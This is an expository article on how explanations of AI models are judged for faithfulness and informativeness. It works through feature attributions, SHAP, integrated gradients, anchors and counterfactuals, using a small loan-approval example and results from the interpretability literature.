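# Faithfulness and informativeness in explanations of AI models

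## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it informative

An explanation of an AI model is a statement about why the model behaves as it does. It can be a set of scores on the inputs, a subset of the model's internal parts, a sentence in English, a simpler model that stands in for the original, or a mathematical proof. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model's actual computation. Informativeness is how much the explanation rules out about the model, beyond what people already knew. An explanation can easily be faithful but uninformative, because someone who says almost nothing about a model will rarely say anything false about it. If only faithfulness is measured, an explanation with hardly any content can therefore get the highest score.

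### Models and the explanations people give of them

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a loan application or a passage of text, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a decision or a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the model's weights, a large collection of numbers that determine the function.

Most current language models are transformers, which compute their outputs in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe the layers as adding to a shared running total called the residual stream. Each layer contributes the output of an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the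 total after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input text. The sum lets researchers speak of what a single component contributed. The contributions are not independent, though, because each component takes the total so far as its own input.

Anyone who holds a network's weights can read every number in it and repeat any computation exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it strange that researchers with this access still cannot say in useful terms how the network does what it does.

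Researchers try to fill that gap with several kinds of explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares some of them on a fact-checking model, which reads a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict. A feature attribution gives every word a number for its contribution to the verdict. A highlight marks only the important words, which in Sun's example are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A verbal explanation gives the reason in free text, and a chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original on inputs close to a given one. A circuit is a subset of the network's internal components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

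Researchers often use ablation to test whether part of the input or of the network's internal signals matters. They replace that part with zero, an average, or a value from another input, then run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can look sensible and have nothing to do with the model's computation. The usual reference for this point is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two terms taken from earlier writers. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation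 may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a separate text generator on explanations written by people. The generator's output will resemble what people write, but nothing in that procedure ties the text to the model that made the prediction.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the predictions with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task. The highlights would indicate whether the model was correct, but they would always be false as an account of its reasons.

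Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanation quality should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-written answers, since a model can reach its output in a way no person would. The argument is weaker for toy models whose workings people already know, which is one reason toy models are useful for checking measures of faithfulness.

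Faithfulness is also about whether an explanation matches the model, not the world. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) pairs software that fits formulas to data with a language description of each formula. On one synthetic dataset the formulas were poor, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the explanation runs converged. A user can get an accurate account of a bad formula, which is desirable because it shows what the formula computes.

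The meaning of "true of the computation" is less settled. If the explanation is itself a model, say a small decision tree, one can count how often its outputs match the original's. Jacovi and Goldberg traced this kind of test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, and they left the assumption's merits open. Taken literally, it seems wrong, because two programs can sort every list correctly, one by swapping neighbours and the other by merging sorted halves. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, where identical outputs may come from robust features in one model and brittle shortcuts in another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the outputs to agree, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate values to agree at each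 layer. The stricter standard matters most for predicting how the model will behave on untested inputs.

The requirement leaves choices open even for plain highlights and attributions. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of three published measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They attribute this to differences in what people take the explanation to claim, which comparisons they use to check the claim, and how they combine the results. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a notice lists income. A reader could take that to mean that a higher income would have reversed the decision, or that income lowered the score more than anything else did. One of these can be true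 while the other is false, so nobody can judge whether the notice is faithful without first specifying what it means.

### Perfectly faithful and still useless

Now suppose the lender tells a rejected applicant, "The model denied your application because its output was 'deny'." *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls this a tautological explanation, one that consists only of the output $f(x)$. It depends on the model, is specific to the applicant and isn't made up, and it meets many of the criteria in the literature for a good explanation. But it tells the applicant nothing new, so the paper defines informativeness by the candidate functions an explanation rules out beyond those that the output alone rules out.

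Proof that a model produced an output does not explain why it did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that convinces a listener that a statement is true without revealing why. A lender could in principle use one to prove that its model returned "deny". The applicant would then be sure of the output but would not know the reasons for it.

The other extreme is the complete record of every operation the network performed on $x$, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation. Every network has one, and it is a formal proof that $f(x)$ equals the output, since anyone can check it line by line. But for a network with a billion weights, the record contains roughly two billion multiplications and additions per word or word fragment, and most people would understand the network no better after reading it.

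Of the two, only the tautology is uninformative. The full record displays most or all of the weights, so a reader who could take it in would be able to rule out nearly every rival account of the model. By the definition above, that makes it about as informative as an explanation can get. Its problem is that it is too large to take in. Requiring explanations to be informative as well as faithful therefore excludes the tautology but not the full record.

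Informativeness, brevity and ease of understanding are separate properties, and each can change without the others. Compressing the full record into a zip file makes it shorter, but it rules out exactly as much as before and is no easier to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use zip files to argue against equating understanding with compression, though they think good explanations do compress. Adding a worked example to a terse rule makes the explanation longer and easier to understand, but may not rule out anything more. Ease also depends on whether the reader knows the concepts the explanation uses.

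One common test does not distinguish between these properties. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. This is a sensible measure of practical value, but an explanation can score zero for several reasons. The tautology would score zero because it contains no information about the model, and the full record would score zero because nobody can learn from it.

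### Three ways of claiming little

Few people would seriously offer the tautology as an explanation, but reasonable explanations can come close to it when their scope is narrow, they lack specificity, or they leave much unexplained.

Scope is the set of inputs and behaviours that an explanation is supposed to cover. Anchors, a type of explanation that Günther and colleagues analyse, make their scope explicit. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 30,000 and debts between 10,000 and 20,000", chosen so that the applicant satisfies it and most others who satisfy it get the same decision. Its coverage is the probability that a random applicant satisfies the rule, and its precision is the share of those applicants who get the same decision. Anyone can reach a precision of 100% by tightening the rule until it fits one applicant and practically nobody else, but the rule then amounts to the tautology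 that applicants identical to this one get this decision.

An explanation with a narrow scope can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the model and so must fail on some inputs, and they suggest grading faithfulness by task or by region of the input space instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. A lender, for example, learns something from knowing that an explanation holds for first-time borrowers. Narrow scope becomes a problem when people report the score without stating the scope. Barez and colleagues make this criticism of research on network internals, where papers often report selected examples or narrow samples and may leave out failures and coverage.

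Specificity is how much detail an explanation gives about what happens within its scope. "The model relied on the applicant's finances" covers every application, but it is so vague that it is very hard to refute. The highlights in Sun's fact-checking example are also vague, though less so. "Rodney" may well matter to the verdict, but the correspondence between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence is what supports it, and Sun notes that scores on single words cannot capture that correspondence.

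*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion paper on what makes explanations good, treats this quality separately from accuracy. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the observed data, $P(x \mid E)$. The paper defines precision, which is different from the anchor's precision, as the expected value of $\log P(x \mid E)$ if the explanation is true. Precision is high when the explanation concentrates its predictions on a few possibilities. "The model denies everyone born on a Tuesday" is precise but almost certainly inaccurate, while the remark about finances fits the data but predicts almost nothing. The precision needed depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a guarantee about a critical system may need a much finer explanation than monitoring or steering does.

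An explanation can also have wide scope and fine detail but leave most of the behaviour unexplained. "Each extra 1,000 of income raises the score by two points" may be exactly right for every applicant, even if income accounts for only a tenth of the differences between scores. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may correctly identify an MLP in a language model that retrieves facts about Paris, but miss the other pathways that contribute to the same answer. They also note that a direction in the network's internal signals that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

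An analyst can often trade one of these weaknesses for another. Suppose a rule gets the loan model's decision wrong for one applicant in ten. The analyst can exclude those applicants from the scope, loosen the rule until it no longer conflicts with their cases, or keep the rule and list them as unexplained. Each option removes the false statements by claiming less. The faithfulness score for what remains may be the same in all three cases, so the analyst has to report what was given up along with the score.

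### A model with four possibilities

These distinctions are easier to handle in a very small model, with two inputs and one output that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the inputs record whether a loan applicant has sufficient income and a clean repayment history, and an output of 1 means approval. An auditor knows that the model rejects applicants who fail both checks (0,0) and approves those who pass both (1,1). The auditor doesn't know what it does with applicants who pass only one, so four functions fit what the auditor knows.

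| Function | Output at (0,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an applicant passes both the income check and the repayment history check, then asks why the model approved the loan. The model may require both checks, require either one, use only income, or use only repayment history. All four functions approve this applicant, so explaining the output at (1,1) means identifying which of them the model computes.

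## Measuring how much an explanation rules out

If we can list the functions a model might compute, we can measure an explanation by how many of them it rules out. The auditor's list has four functions, and the approval itself rules out none of them.

If $N$ functions fit what the auditor knows before the explanation, and $M$ still fit afterwards, then the explanation's content in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{M}.$$

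Each bit of content halves the list of functions. The tautology leaves all four functions, so its content is $\log_2(4/4) = 0$ bits. The full truth table leaves one, so its content is $\log_2(4/1) = 2$ bits.

A feature attribution can fall in between. Suppose the lender uses Shapley values, a standard way of dividing an output among the inputs, and takes an applicant who fails both checks as the baseline. Each check then gets half the credit for the approval whether the model computes AND or OR, so equal attributions leave both functions on the list and provide 1 bit. The content depends on the model as well as the method. If the model used income alone, the same method would give income all the credit, which would identify the function and provide 2 bits.

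### When there are too many functions to count

If incomes can take any value, infinitely many functions fit what the auditor knows before an explanation, and infinitely many usually still fit afterward, so the ratio is meaningless. Günther and colleagues designed their framework for this situation.

They start from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, which represents what the reader already knows about the model $f$. It might contain all decision trees of depth three or less, or all differentiable functions that fit the training data. The reader then sees the output for an input $x_0$, which leaves

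$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\}.$$

Next the reader sees the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0) \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(g, x_0)$ is the explanation the same method would produce for the model $g$. Some methods, such as anchors, allow several valid explanations of one output. For these methods, $g$ stays in the set if the explanation the reader received would also be valid for $g$.

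An explanation is non-trivial if it removes at least one function, so that $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is strictly smaller than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. That is a low bar, because someone could add a few absurd functions to the class just so that the explanation would exclude them. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining functions have a strictly lower Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory of how flexible a class of functions is:

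$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n} \,\right].$$

To compute the complexity, we draw $n$ inputs at random and toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. We then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those labels, and average its agreement over all draws and tosses. If outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, a class that can match any labels scores 1. A class with only one function scores 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the labels cancel out on average. An informative explanation therefore leaves a set of functions that fits random labels less well.

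The four-function example shows why $n$ matters. Here rejection is $-1$, approval is $+1$, and the four kinds of applicant are equally likely to be drawn. With $n = 1$, the complexity is $1/2$ both for the full list and for AND and OR alone, so equal attributions count as uninformative. With $n = 2$, the complexity falls from $7/16$ for the full list to $3/8$ for AND and OR. AND and OR each treat an applicant who passes only the income check just like one who passes only the repayment check. Neither function can therefore fit a draw in which those two applicants have opposite labels, a limitation that a draw of one applicant can't reveal.

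### Gradients on a line, a wiggly line and a tree

By this definition, the tautology is trivial, and so is any explanation that ignores the model. For example, a lender could highlight the largest number on the application, report how income and debt vary together among similar applicants, or make up a reason. In each case, every function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ would get the same explanation, so the explanation would rule none of them out.

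A gradient does depend on the model, since it lists how steeply the output rises or falls at $x_0$ as each input changes. If the reader knows that the model is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$, and the reader can compute $b = f(x_0) - w \cdot x_0$. Only one function remains, so the complexity drops to 0.

Now suppose the model is only nearly linear, meaning it is differentiable and stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear function. For example, $2x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $2x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from $-8$ to $12$. The slope at one applicant's income depends mostly on where that income falls in the sine wave's cycle. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients on this class are non-trivial but not informative.

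The proof shows that for every function the gradient rules out, a nearly identical function that the gradient allows fits the random labels equally well. Take any sample of inputs with coin-toss labels, and let $g$ be any function with the right output at $x_0$, whatever its gradient there. The sample almost surely doesn't contain $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of the sampled inputs. Build a new function that equals $f$ within half the ball's radius of $x_0$, equals $g$ outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. It has the same output and gradient as $f$ at $x_0$, so it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. It also equals $g$ at every sampled input, so it fits the labels exactly as well. This works for every $g$ and almost every sample, so the two complexities are equal.

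The new function must also stay within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function, which it does if the ball is small enough, because $f$ and $g$ are continuous and have the same value at $x_0$. The same construction proves the result for all differentiable functions with values between $-1$ and $1$.

The gradient of a depth-three decision tree is another example of an explanation that is non-trivial but not informative. Such a tree sorts inputs into groups using at most three threshold questions and gives every input in a group the same output. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except on the boundaries between groups, where it doesn't exist. A gradient of zero at $x_0$ rules out the trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$, but in each of those trees the boundary can be moved slightly without changing the output for any sampled input.

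### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues concede that their results for gradients may look obvious in hindsight, since a gradient depends only on the model's behaviour very close to $x_0$. But they find much the same pattern for methods that draw on more of the model's behaviour: SHAP, which computes Shapley values from averages over the data; anchors, which are the rules with coverage and precision from the loan example; and counterfactual explanations, which are inputs that would have received a different decision.

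| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
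| Anchor, precision of 100% | | a decision tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

SHAP needs a different proof, because editing a function near $x_0$ doesn't give it the required SHAP values. Those values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled input in its own group, small enough to contain no input that shares a feature value with $x_0$. The tree can then match any labels on the sample, and its outputs elsewhere can still produce the required SHAP values.

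The result also holds for generalized additive models $g_1(x^{(1)}) + \dots + g_d(x^{(d)})$ built from such trees. This is more surprising, because for these models SHAP recovers exactly how far each term at $x_0$ lies above or below its average. The explanation is faithful, but someone who learns from it what an income of 30,000 contributed to one applicant's score still can't tell what an income of 31,000 would contribute.

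Limiting the tree's depth changes the result, because some labellings become impossible. SHAP values add up to $f(x_0)$ minus the model's average output, so a reader who knows $f(x_0)$ can work out the average. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ groups, and if it needs all of them to fit the sampled labels, it has little freedom left to match that average.

SHAP can also be uninformative because some inputs never occur. The common version of SHAP combines feature values from different people, so it may use the model's output for combinations that no applicant has. Günther and colleagues construct a case in which two features are always equal in the data. By adjusting the outputs for unequal pairs, they can give the same SHAP values to models that make quite different decisions on real data.

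An anchor with 100% precision and positive coverage avoids these problems because it fixes the decision for a whole group of applicants. The nearest counterfactual does something similar, since everyone closer to $x_0$ than the counterfactual must get the same decision as $x_0$. But in practice, programs search for some nearby input with a different decision and don't prove that it is the nearest, so the counterfactual they find fixes the decision at only one more point.

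### Adding an assumption or a guarantee

One way to make an explanation informative is to establish that the model is simple. For gradients, a limit on the slopes is not enough, and the slopes must also change slowly:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \beta \|x - y\|.$$

When $\beta = 0$ the function is linear, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the condition stops excluding anything. A smooth model can still be accurate. Günther and colleagues point to image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature.

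The other way is to add a guarantee about a region around $x_0$. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as an explanation with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$. The explanation may change between any two inputs within $r$ of $x_0$ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. Gradients with this guarantee are informative on the class of functions with limited slopes, where gradients alone are not.

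For example, suppose a lender reports that an applicant's score rises by 2 points for each extra 1,000 of income. The lender also guarantees that, for incomes within 5,000 of the applicant's, this slope changes by at most 0.02 for every 1,000. The applicant can then predict that another 5,000 would add 10 points, with an error of at most $\tfrac{0.02}{2} \times 5^2 = 0.25$ points. But someone has to prove the guarantee, and testing a few hundred nearby incomes wouldn't be enough, because the score could fluctuate between them. Proving the guarantee may therefore take more work than computing the explanation.

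These results matter for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single decisions are appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and they mention the Act specifically. They argue that nobody can deduce anything tangible from these explanations unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. Their proofs assume exact calculations and apply even when the provider is honest, so better software and good intentions wouldn't solve the problem.

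### Where the definition falls short

That conclusion is too strong for some of the methods. Suppose an anchor is the rule that applicants with incomes below 30,000 get the same decision, and it has 99% precision. By the definition of precision, a random applicant who satisfies the rule has a 99% chance of getting that decision, however deep the tree is, which is useful to know. The anchor counts as uninformative only because Rademacher complexity is calculated by picking the best-fitting function after the applicants are sampled, and some deep tree will have its 1% of exceptions at exactly those applicants. SHAP values also give the average output even where they count as uninformative. The negative result for gradients is more convincing, because a slope at one point gives no such statistics about other applicants.

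How much an explanation rules out also depends on the class of functions the reader starts from. Equal attributions give 1 bit of information to the auditor, who already knows how the model treats applicants who fail both checks. Someone who knows only that the model approved this applicant starts with eight possible functions, and equal attributions reduce these to two, which gives 2 bits. Equal attributions give no information to someone who already knows that the model treats the two checks alike and rejects applicants who fail both.

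This dependence is reasonable, since how informative something is depends on what people already knew. But it makes negative results easier to prove, because a large enough class contains functions that behave in almost any way. Training surely produces only a small part of all differentiable functions, though no one has an exact description of that part. The proofs don't settle whether a gradient is informative about a trained network, because that depends on how many of the more erratic functions the reader can rule out.

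Informativeness is also a yes-or-no property. Gradients are informative for any finite $\beta$, however large, and Günther and colleagues leave open which values would make them useful in practice. Bits measure how much an explanation rules out, but calculating them requires counting the network settings that would yield that explanation. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which is a finite number but too many for anyone to check.

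Neither measure depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "The model would have rejected you if you had failed the income check." This leaves two possible models, AND and income alone, so it is worth 1 bit, just like equal attributions. But an applicant about to lose their job should much prefer the counterfactual, because equal attributions leave open both AND, which would reject them after the job loss, and OR, which would not. Günther and colleagues see an advantage in not specifying what the information is about, because it makes their negative results more general. However, a positive result then doesn't guarantee that the explanation answers the reader's question.

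An explanation can be informative in Günther and colleagues' sense and still be false as stated. Suppose a program reverses the sign of every gradient before showing it, so that a higher income appears to lower the score when it raises it. Two functions have the same reversed gradients exactly when they have the same gradients, so $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ doesn't change. The definition measures what a reader who knows the method could infer. Günther and colleagues describe it as more general than many definitions of faithfulness, and it excludes explanations that have nothing to do with the model, but it can't replace a check that the explanation's claims are true.

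### Content as what a statement excludes

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has more content the more possible observations it rules out, long before anyone applied this idea to AI models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Popper when they require explanations of neural networks to yield testable predictions.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, showed how to calculate how much a statement rules out. They imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible results. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second is a young woman fits four of these results and excludes the other 60. The weakest statements that aren't tautologies exclude only one result each.

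They measure the amount of content in two ways, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives compact formulas. If $p(s)$ is the probability of a statement $s$ before anyone learns whether it is true, then

$$\mathrm{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s), \qquad \mathrm{inf}(s) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)}.$$

When all possibilities are equally likely, $\mathrm{inf}$ is the bit count from the loan example. The statement about the young man and woman gives $\log_2(64/4) = 4$ bits, and the weakest statement gives about 0.02. Bits are convenient because they add up for independent facts. Learning that the model rejects applicants who pass only the income check excludes half of the auditor's four functions, and so does learning that it rejects those who pass only the repayment check. Each fact gives 1 bit, and together they give 2, even though they exclude three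 quarters of the functions rather than all of them.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel assume an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. The equation "17 × 19 = 323" gives such a receiver no information. Günther and colleagues idealize in a similar way by ignoring how people would extract information from an explanation.

A contradiction excludes every possibility, so it has the maximum content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this and call a contradiction "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi disagrees and counts only true statements as information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he scores a true statement's informativeness as $1 - \Theta^2$, where $\Theta$ runs from 0 for an exact description of the situation to 1 for a tautology.

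But a strict requirement of truth can exclude useful statements. In the encyclopedia's example, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The statement "201 people will come" is false, but it is more informative than the true statement "Between 100 and 200 people will come." Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treated choosing what to believe as a gamble in which a person accepts some risk of error for more information. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that people often prefer a narrow estimate that just misses the true value to a wide one that contains it.

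The acceptable error depends on how the reader will use the statement. A caterer who prepares for 201 guests when 200 come wastes one meal, but an applicant who raises their income to a stated threshold that is 1% too low may be rejected again.

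## Attributions required to add up to the output

Many attribution methods guarantee that their scores account for the whole output. The completeness axiom states this guarantee as an equation. Let $\phi_i$ be the score for feature $i$, and let $x'$ be a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image or a loan applicant who fails every check. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

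If a model gives an applicant 700 points and the baseline applicant 600, the attributions must add up to exactly 100 points. This completeness axiom is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, which is a subset of the network and is complete if it includes everything the model uses for a behaviour.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Plain gradients don't satisfy completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input model equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the model's only input gets no credit, but completeness requires a score of 1 because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x' = 0$.

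Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that the attributions are comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium. They relied on axioms partly because they couldn't find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or unnatural test data.

Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

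$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. The attributions therefore add up to

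$$\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x').$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. If the scores don't add up to roughly the right total, the user knows to take more points.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost or payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

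$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In any order, the changes add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so their averages do too. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it is the completeness axiom under another name.

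The requirement that attributions add up to the output is usually combined with three other axioms. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable features. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires a feature's score for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its scores for each model. For a given $v$, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee claimed that it is also the only one that satisfies a different list of axioms, which leaves out symmetry, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that crediting the features in one fixed order satisfies that list too.

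### The same scores for AND and OR

For the loan applicant who passes both checks, with a baseline applicant who fails both, the Shapley calculation has only two orders to average.

| Model | Credit if income comes first | Credit if repayment comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | income 0, repayment 1 | income 1, repayment 0 | 1/2 each |
| OR | income 1, repayment 0 | income 0, repayment 1 | 1/2 each |

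Integrated gradients needs a function that is also defined between the four corners, so we write AND as $x_1 x_2$ and OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to either input is $\alpha$ for AND and $1 - \alpha$ for OR, and both derivatives integrate to one half.

A different complete method would also fail to distinguish AND from OR if it satisfied symmetry. Swapping the inputs changes neither function, so the two scores must be equal, and completeness requires them to add up to 1. Each input therefore gets a score of 1/2 in both cases.

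The auditor already knew the total, because it is the output at $(1,1)$ minus the output at $(0,0)$. What the auditor learns comes from how the method divides it. The Shapley value for income is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + f(1,0) - f(0,1)}{2},$$

so the scores reveal the difference between the two unknown outputs but not the outputs themselves. That difference is 0 for both AND and OR.

Completeness guarantees very little about the individual scores, because giving every feature an equal share of the total satisfies it, whatever the model does. Equal shares also satisfy symmetry and linearity, and only the dummy axiom rules them out.

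An input's effects can also cancel, leaving it with a score of 0. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(1,1)$ the output is 0, the same as at the baseline $(0,0)$, and both Shapley values are 0, just as they would be for a model that always outputs 0. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this cancelling as a general limitation of Shapley values for single predictions.

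### Choosing a baseline, a path and a way to remove features

Changing the baseline can change what the auditor learns from the scores. If the baseline applicant fails only the income check, income scores 1 and repayment 0 under AND, while both score 0 under OR. The total is now informative because the auditor didn't know the baseline output. The auditor can't distinguish AND from a model that uses income alone with this baseline, but can identify all four functions by combining the scores from both baselines.

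Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then gets a score of zero, which keeps the explanation focused on what the applicant can act on. But age gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily, so the scores would mislead someone checking for discrimination. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations, and describes several methods that average over many baselines. Averaging reduces the dependence on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose which baselines to average.

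Complete methods can give different attributions even when they use the same baseline. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input $(5,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions must add up to 216. Integrated gradients divides this total in proportion to the inputs, giving 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$. For the Shapley value, $x_1$ adds 125 if it is changed first and 215 if it is changed second, which averages to 170 and leaves 46 for $x_2$. The results differ because integrated gradients changes both features together in going from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value changes them one at a time.

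The straight path can also make the scores depend on inputs that never occur. The function $x_1^2 x_2$ agrees with AND for all four kinds of applicant, but integrated gradients gives income two thirds of the credit and repayment one third, entirely because of how the function behaves at fractional inputs that no applicant has.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so computing Shapley values also requires choosing how to handle missing features. The common version of SHAP fills them in with values from other people. Another option is to average the output over people who share the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options agree only when the features are independent.

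The second option can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model outputs $y^2$ and doesn't use $x$, but the only data point with $x = 5$ also has $y = 5$. Knowing that $x = 5$ therefore reveals the output, and each feature gets a score of about 11.25. If every feature value of an input is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the input, so all the features get equal scores whatever the model computes, as they did with the artificial trick. Sundararajan and Najmi also tested a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores.

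Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting these choices along with the scores.

### What the scores can't establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, a positive score from a complete and linear attribution method can't support the inference that raising the feature would raise the output. People often read positive scores this way. The linearity condition applies when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's score to be the one it would get from its own function alone.

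The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline distribution must put some probability outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ordinary neural networks meet both assumptions.

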